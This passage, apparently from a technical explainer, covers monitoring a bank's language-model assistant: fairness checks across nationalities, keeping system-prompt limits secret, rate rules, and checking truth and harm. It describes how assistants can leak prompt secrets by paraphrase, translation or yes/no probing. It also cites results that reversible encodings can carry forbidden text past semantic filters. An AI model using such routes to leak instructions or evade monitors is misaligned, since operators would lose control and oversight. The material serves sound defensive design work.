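The formula is probably stricter than the bank wants, because a customer who asks which identity documents she needs should get an answer that depends on her nationality. To allow for such cases, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sorts pairs of requests into those that should get the same response, those that need the demographic information, and those where either is acceptable. The bank would have to sort requests the same way before anyone could monitor R8.

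### What random replies change

Language models usually pick their words at random from a probability distribution, so a difference between two replies to the same request could be due to chance. The Portuguese customer might have got the refund on a second try. Turning the randomness down doesn't fully solve this. When Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, gave GPT-4o-mini the same complaints twice, some time apart, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, the decisions matched in 97.2% of cases.

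The bank could instead require that the set of possible replies be the same for every nationality. This requirement is too weak, as an example from Clarkson and Schneider shows. A system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it passes. But if it chooses among the three options with equal probability, its output equals the secret two-thirds of the time. An assistant that grants refunds to 90% of Danish customers and 10% of Portuguese ones would also pass.

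A better requirement, which Demir and colleagues call invariance, is that each kind of behaviour should be about equally likely for two prompts that differ only in demographic information. "Behaviour" covers conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone, so harmless differences in wording don't count. They concede that no general method extracts all this from free text. For a refund decision this is easy, because the bank can compare the amounts.

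The check is now statistical. Suppose the assistant grants 60% of requests from one group and 50% from the other. At the usual 5% significance level, the bank needs nearly 400 independent chats per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the rates are 9.1% and 8.6%, it needs about 50,000 per group. No number of chats can prove that two rates are exactly equal, so the bank also has to decide how large a gap to tolerate.

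### Storing the other conversation, or creating it

A monitor for R8 has to compare each chat with others. If chats arrive one after another, the simplest method is to store them all, but Finkbeiner and colleagues show that this is sometimes wasteful. For a rule that every chat must open with the same greeting, the monitor can keep the first chat and compare all others with it. For a rule that chats that agree on one thing must also agree on another, it has to remember the second thing for every version of the first. R8 is such a rule, so its monitor must remember the reply to every different request. Hahn, Stenger and Tentrup (2019), in *Constraint-Based Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, likewise note that each new trace must be compatible with every earlier one.

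RVHyper, a tool for monitoring HyperLTL rules, saves memory by discarding a trace if another stored trace imposes all the same requirements. It also uses a tree to store the beginnings that traces share only once.

The verdicts a monitor can reach depend on the form of the rule. It can refute a rule about all pairs of traces, but it can never confirm one unless the rule is trivial, because the next chat may conflict with an earlier one. When the number of traces is unlimited, a monitor can rarely reach any verdict on a rule of the form "for every trace there is another trace such that…", because a trace without a partner may get one later, and a new trace may arrive without one. If the bank fixes the number of chats in advance, the monitor can decide after the last chat.

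Customers rarely type exactly the same request, so a monitor that compared only identical requests would have little to compare. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that raises an alarm when two similar inputs lead to dissimilar outputs. It stores all past decisions, searches them for inputs close to the new one, and shows the conflicting cases to a human. For text, a separate model can turn each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings are close together.

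Gupta and colleagues tested the monitor on classifiers with up to 350 million parameters, and it took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision. They didn't test it on chats, where similarity is harder to judge. For example, "You charged the fee once" and "You charged the fee twice" are close in wording but need different answers.

Their rule is also weaker than R8 because it concerns only the decisions in the log. It is therefore an ordinary safety property of one long trace, the bank's entire log. Once the log contains two conflicting decisions, no later entry can undo the violation. But a log without conflicts doesn't show how the assistant would have treated a pair of customers who never came.

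Comparing groups takes much less memory, because the monitor can keep running counts and discard the chats. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update an estimate of a system's bias after every observation, in less than a millisecond, and give a bound on the error. For some of these monitors the bound holds at all times at once, and for others only at each time separately. A bank that checks the estimate after every chat and acts on the first alarming value needs the first kind, because with the second kind each check adds another chance of a false alarm.

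But a gap between groups doesn't prove a violation of R8, because Portuguese customers may have complained about different fees. Unfair decisions in opposite directions can also cancel out, so decisions can be unfair even when there is no gap.

The bank can avoid both problems by creating the second conversation itself. It takes a real chat, changes the stated nationality and runs the assistant again. Finkbeiner and colleagues find that a fixed number of runs side by side is the easiest case to monitor. A gate could do this before releasing each reply, roughly doubling the computation, though a single pair of random replies is weak evidence. In long chats, the copied history contains the assistant's earlier replies to the real customer, so the rerun tests only the newest reply. If the assistant treated her unfairly in turn 1, that reply appears in both versions and comparing them won't reveal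 the unfairness.

### A test on bank complaints

Priest ran a large test of this kind on 1,000 complaints from a public database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Two language models each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, meant to sound like writers of different age, region, education and social status, with instructions to keep all the facts. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. They were the language models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and Jev, which returns a probability for each remedy.

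| System | Pairs of versions with different decisions on money | Complaints whose 36 versions did not all get the same decision on money |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

The gaps between groups were much smaller. Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but no gap in the share of monetary remedies exceeded half a percentage point. So a monitor that compares pairs would raise many alarms on these systems, and one that compares groups would raise few or none. Both would be correct, because the first checks that the same complaint always gets the same answer, while the second checks that no group does worse on average.

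Identical texts didn't always get the same decision, so style doesn't explain all of the disagreement between versions. Changed facts seem to explain little of it. Two other language models audited a sample of rewrites and found material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them. GPT-4o-mini's decisions disagreed almost as often on the rewrites that passed the audit as on all of the rewrites.

Priest also tried a remedy, rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's gaps for education and social status by about 90%, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps and did not make individual decisions more stable.

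For R8, the bank can act more directly by using an input rail to remove the stated nationality before the message reaches the model. A reply cannot depend on something the model never received, so this enforces R8 even though no single chat can reveal a violation. The guarantee holds only if the labeler finds every statement of nationality and nothing else in the message gives it away. The bank also has to let the nationality through when the customer asks about identity documents.

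The complaints test varied writing style, not nationality, so it offers no direct evidence on R8, and results for one cue may not carry over to another. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Tonneau and colleagues found, over 14.8 million prompts, that different cues for the same group change a model's responses in only partly overlapping ways. It also reports that none of the 36 comparisons Vohra and Ravikiran planned between applications that differed only by name remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Switching between rating and ranking the applications had about as large an effect as changing the names.

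R8 also covers more than refund decisions. Demir and colleagues trained a small model with several methods and found that one method did well on yes-or-no tests of bias but much worse on free-form answers. A bank that compares only refund amounts could miss a difference in tone or advice.

Test results also go out of date. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, made 248,400 calls to language models over 13 months, asking them to decide on investments in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year after the first round, two of its four models had been retired and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth had kept its identifier, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly, and its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Some providers promised no notice of changes and none promised more than six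 months, so the bank should repeat its test on a schedule as well as after every announced update.

### Secrets in the system prompt

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the chat begins. Suppose the bank's prompt tells the assistant to offer at most 50 euros as a goodwill payment, and the bank doesn't want customers to know this limit.

A rule against quoting the prompt is easy to enforce. It is a safety property of a single trace, and the gate can use ordinary code to block any reply that contains, say, eight consecutive words of the prompt. But the assistant can still reveal what the prompt says without quoting it. It can write "I could go up to fifty", translate the instruction into French, or answer yes when a customer asks whether the limit is below 60 euros. A labeler can catch some of these replies, but not a hint spread over many harmless-looking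 ones.

The stronger rule, that replies reveal nothing about the limit, compares runs with different prompts. If one prompt says 50 euros and another says 80, customers who write the same messages should get the same replies with the same probabilities. This requirement is called noninterference. An assistant that does its job violates it, because a persistent customer ends up with 50 euros under one prompt and 80 under the other. If the rule covered the entire prompt, it would allow only instructions that have no effect.

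Bollig describes a weaker requirement called opacity, which says an observer must never be certain that a secret event has happened. Some run without the event must always fit everything the observer has seen. Here the secret event is the bank setting the limit at 50 euros. If an assistant with a limit of 80 might also have stopped at 50, the customer cannot be certain, and the secret is opaque. But opacity holds even if she can be 99% sure. Checking it also requires a model of all the runs that fit her observations, which nobody has for a language model.

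The bank has to decide which parts of the prompt may influence replies. The limit has to influence them, so the bank should accept that patient customers can work it out. Other secrets, such as a password for an internal system, don't need to influence any reply. For these, Finkbeiner and colleagues discuss comparing a run that uses the real secret with one that uses a dummy. They also mention secure multi-execution, which runs several copies of a program and gives the copy that serves outsiders default values instead of secrets. The equivalent in a chat is to leave the password out of the prompt.

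### Rates and averages

Some rules allow individual failures but limit their number. Suppose the bank allows at most 5 refusals in any 100 consecutive replies, counted across all chats. This is a safety property of the log, and the sixth refusal within 100 replies completes a bad prefix. The monitor only has to store the positions of the last five refusals. At each new refusal, it checks whether the oldest of those five is among the previous 99 replies.

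A gate for this rule can interfere with the other gates. If the assistant has already refused five times and the next candidate reply contains a card number, the gate for R2 would send another refusal. The bank can avoid this by masking the number instead, or by leaving the gates' own refusals out of the count.

A rule about a long-run average isn't monitorable, because no prefix, however long, settles whether the rule is met. Suppose customers should wait at most ten seconds for a reply on average, over an unlimited number of replies. If the first 100 replies take 20 seconds each and the next 900 take 5 seconds each, the average falls to 6.5 seconds. If replies continue to take 5 seconds, the average approaches 5. Neither a slow start nor a fast one affects the long-run average.

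In *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023) study properties that assign each trace a number instead of "obeys" or "breaks". They formalize which claims about that number a finite prefix of the trace can refute.

| Quantity | Claims that a prefix can refute when they are false | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest wait | "At least *v* seconds" | Safe |
| Longest wait | "At most *v* seconds" | Co-safe |
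| Long-run average wait | None | Live and co-live |

Once one wait has lasted 40 seconds, the longest wait is at least 40 seconds whatever happens next, which refutes the claim that it is at most 30. A limit on the longest wait is therefore an ordinary safety property, even though the longest wait itself is a co-safe quantity. R4's limit on promised refunds works the same way. "Live" means that some false claims of the form "at least *v*" are never refuted, and "co-live" means the same for "at most *v*". For the long-run average, no claim of either form is ever settled.

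Discounted totals fall in between. Suppose each wait counts 10% less than the one before, and no wait can exceed a minute. After 50 replies, later waits can add at most about 0.5% of the largest possible total, so the monitor can already estimate the final value closely. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a monitor with finitely many states can approximate such quantities to any desired precision. But the discount gives the most weight to the earliest replies, which is rarely what a bank cares about.

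A rule about an average over all chats the assistant could have is a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider show, for example, that no finite set of observations can refute a limit on mean response time, because a further run with many quick responses could always bring the mean down. A monitor could instead check a stricter rule that limits the longest response time in each run.

Often the simplest solution is to take the average over a fixed period. If the rule covers each calendar month, the monitor keeps a sum and a count and gives a verdict on the last day. The bank can also estimate the long-run average from the replies so far, with a margin of error, but this assumes that future replies will resemble past ones. The bank therefore has to restart the estimate when the model changes.

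### Truth and harm

Suppose the assistant tells customers in both March and April that the branch on Station Road opens at nine, but the branch changes its hours between the two chats. The statement is true in March and false in April, even though the two transcripts can be identical word for word. "Say only true things" is therefore not a property of transcripts, and a monitor could not check it by storing more chats or observing them for longer.

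The monitor needs the missing fact in the trace. If the bank's software looks up the opening hours and records the result, the rule becomes *always (states opening hours → agrees with the database)*, which a gate can enforce. The gate guarantees that the stated hours match the database, but not that they match the bank's actual hours. According to *SoK*, human fact-checkers similarly compare a claim with a web of accepted sources rather than directly with the world. The survey's proposed formal criterion for a justified verdict is that the evidence must entail it.

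The bank could adapt this criterion by requiring that every factual claim in a reply follow from a document the system retrieved during the chat, which a labeler would have to judge. The rule would block true claims that no retrieved document supports and allow false claims that appear in one, but the record would at least contain both the claims and the documents.

Harm is even harder to observe because it usually happens after the chat. Explaining how to transfer 5,000 euros helps a customer buying a used car but hurts one who is on the phone with a fraudster. Harm also involves a comparison with what would have happened without the reply, which is again a second trace, but one that never occurs.

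Many developers therefore use a classifier that judges whether a text is harmful from its meaning. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that such semantic filtering has limits that a better classifier cannot remove. Models can write programs, so a filter may have to judge what a program would do. As with Colang scripts, Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that judges this correctly for every program.

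According to a separate argument in the same paper, if the model can apply any reversible encoding and the recipient may know how to undo it, any harmless-looking text could encode forbidden text. A filter that must never let forbidden content through in any encoding would then have to block everything.

Both results concern perfect filters in the worst case. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because their inputs and memory are bounded, although judging what programs do remains difficult in practice. The encoding argument covers bounded texts, but it assumes that the model follows arbitrary encoding instructions without error. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove under cryptographic assumptions that for some models no efficient filter can reliably recognise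 harmful prompts. A real classifier could still be right about nearly every ordinary message to a bank, and only labelled examples can show whether it is. The results do rule out a guarantee against every possible attacker, at least for an assistant that is allowed to write anything.

The bank's assistant can choose its replies from an approved set instead of writing them. Glukhov and colleagues note that a provider can impose this limit, but that it makes the assistant less useful. The loss is small for questions about opening hours and fees. For other questions, the bank can replace the rule it wants with one about observable events.

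| What the bank wants | What a monitor can check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| True statements about fees and opening hours | The reply agrees with the bank's database | Errors in the database |
| True statements about other topics | Each claim follows from a document retrieved in this chat | Errors in the documents |
| No help for fraudsters | No instructions for a transfer to a new payee until the customer has seen a fraud warning | Customers who ignore the warning, and fraud through known payees |
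| No harmful investment advice | No reply recommends a particular investment | Bad general advice |

The checks in the first and third rows can be nearly exact if the facts come from the bank's own systems. The other two depend on a labeler. Even an exact check can be a poor substitute, and the bank can't tell from the chats alone. To find out whether the fraud warning works, it has to compare the chats that passed the monitor with the fraud reports customers file weeks later.
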